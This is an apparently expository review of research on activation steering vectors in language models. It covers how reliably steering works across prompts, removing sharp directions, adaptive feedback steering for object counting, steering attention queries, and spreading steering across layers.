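A steering vector's average effect can hide large differences between prompts. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin et al., 2024) measured steerability separately for each question in 40 datasets, on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and in several, steering moved the model away from the desired answer on nearly half of the questions. Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked much better when the desired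 answer was "Yes" instead of "No", or "A" instead of "B", even though the training examples were balanced.

The same datasets tended to be hard to steer in both models, so the difficulty comes mainly from the behavior or its examples. Vectors usually kept working when Tan and colleagues changed the instructions in the prompt, but less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both sets of instructions. This is inconvenient because users often want to steer a model toward behavior it doesn't already show.

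Later work has explained some of this variation. Tan and colleagues used one layer per model for all datasets, and Gadgil and colleagues showed that choosing the layer for each question recovers some of the lost steerability. Braun and colleagues tried seven ways of wording the training prompts and found that all had a positive effect on average, but each still often had the opposite effect on individual examples. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) leaves open whether the cause is a mismatch between adding a vector and the way the model represents the behavior.

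A more recent explanation is that a small part of the vector causes most of the damage. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) calculates how the loss on a desired first token curves as the steering vector changes. It calls the 15 directions with the strongest curvature sharp and subtracts the vector's component along them, which removes only about 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length. The main term in its curvature matrix is the average over prompts of $G_k$, the matrix FishBack uses to measure changes in the output. Both methods therefore avoid directions in which a small push disturbs many predictions.

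In all 25 tests on generated text, the cleaned vector did better than the original. In Qwen2.5-7B, vectors meant to strengthen refusal had instead lowered the refusal rate from 78% to 36–44%, depending on the layer. After cleaning, they raised it to 88–98%. Reversing the faulty vectors also helped, but less. The original vectors came from only 20 pairs of examples and were unusually poor, so the gains may be smaller for well-made vectors.

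Azizi and colleagues also report that steering along the sharp component alone reverses behavior in all 36 of their conditions. This is weaker evidence because they count a prompt as reversed whenever the undesired first token is more probable than the desired one, even if that was already true without steering. By this measure, random vectors also "reversed" 60% to 86% of prompts in most conditions.

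### Sensitive directions and finite steps

Sensitive directions can also be the most useful ones if they affect the right quantity. In *AROMA*, Zhaoning Zhang (2026) steered how Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, a model that reads images and text, counts objects. In one attention head with 128 dimensions, four directions accounted for 89.8% of the sensitivity of the predicted count but only 9.5% of the activation's squared length. Scaling up only these four components therefore moved the activation less than a third as far as scaling the whole head, and accuracy on the development images was 33%. When the change along the same four directions was made as large as the whole-head change, accuracy rose to 53%, compared with 51% for scaling the whole head.

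Short pushes changed the count almost exactly as the first-order calculation predicted, but the predictions were less accurate for longer pushes. A further experiment gave the controller the right answer for 112 images that the model had miscounted. The controller took up to 20 short steps within the four directions, and after each one it recalculated the best direction for raising the right number above its strongest competitor. It succeeded on 91 images (81%). A controller that took steps of the same lengths but never changed direction succeeded on 17 (15%). Letting the adaptive controller use all 128 dimensions added only one success.

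The fixed direction fails partly because the competing answer changes. A push that raises "three" above "two" may raise "four" even more. In a second model, Idefics-9B, the first-order predictions stayed nearly exact over the tested range, yet a fixed direction reached only 2.8% of the targets, compared with 53.2% for the adaptive controller. So when a constant vector fails to reach a target, feedback applied at the same place may still reach it. But in a later test on natural images, a typical feedback correction took nine steps and about 20 times as long as an ordinary forward pass.

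### Steering what attention looks for

Another way to limit the damage is to steer attention queries instead of the residual stream. In attention, each token forms a query, a vector that determines which earlier tokens it draws information from. Changing the query changes only the weights of an average, so the head's output remains a mixture of information already in the context, a limit that doesn't apply when steering the residual stream.

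*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) compared steering the residual stream with steering the attention queries at layer 17, on a task with checkable answers: finding short, safe or long paths through a grid. At a fixed strength, steering the residual stream changed the activations of later layers by one to two orders of magnitude more than steering the queries. When the strength was varied, query steering achieved comparable success with much less change in the next-token probabilities, which suggests that the difference wasn't only due to a smaller dose. Stronger steering of the residual stream mostly added distortion. An attention head can only retrieve information that the context contains, which protects the text but also limits what steering the queries can achieve.

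### Does spreading the dose help?

Rotation is still limited when a push is spread over several layers. If the layers pass every push on unchanged, three pushes of 100 in the same direction turn a stream of length 100 by 72 degrees, the same as one push of 300. The layers between the pushes receive a stream turned by only 45 and then 63 degrees, which may disturb them less. The stream usually gets longer with depth, so later pushes also have to be longer to turn it as far.

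Combining pushes in different directions weakens the stream's alignment with each one. If a stream of length 100 receives three pushes of length 100, all at right angles to one another and to the stream, the result has length 200 and an alignment of 0.5 with each push, compared with 0.71 for a single push. This fits Liu's finding that steering several neurons at equally large doses made the text collapse. With carefully chosen doses, though, steering two neurons together raised the success rate on Qwen2.5-3B from 83% to 100%.

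In *First-Order Steering*, the benefit of steering all layers instead of one varied greatly between models. On Qwen, an average of 64.7% of answers showed the intended behavior with one layer steered, and 81.2% did with all layers steered. Gemma's rate barely changed, from 32.0% to 34.3%, and Mistral's fell from 42.5% to 35.4%. The fixed-dose comparison by Góral and colleagues can't show whether steering all layers works better than steering one, because it did not test single-layer steering.

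Steering more layers may give finer control over the strength. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) steers by scaling attention keys, the vectors that queries are compared with. Raising the scaling factor changed the model's activations almost immediately and then had little further effect, while steering more layers increased the change smoothly. This may not hold when steering adds vectors to the residual stream, which does not saturate the way attention weights can.

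None of these experiments measured both the trigger dose and the collapse dose for the same behavior under single-layer and multi-layer steering. Spreading the push across layers widens the usable window only if it raises the collapse dose by a larger factor than it raises the trigger dose. An experiment could test this by using the same direction at every layer, scaling each push to the norm of the residual stream, and generating answers long enough to show when the text breaks down.
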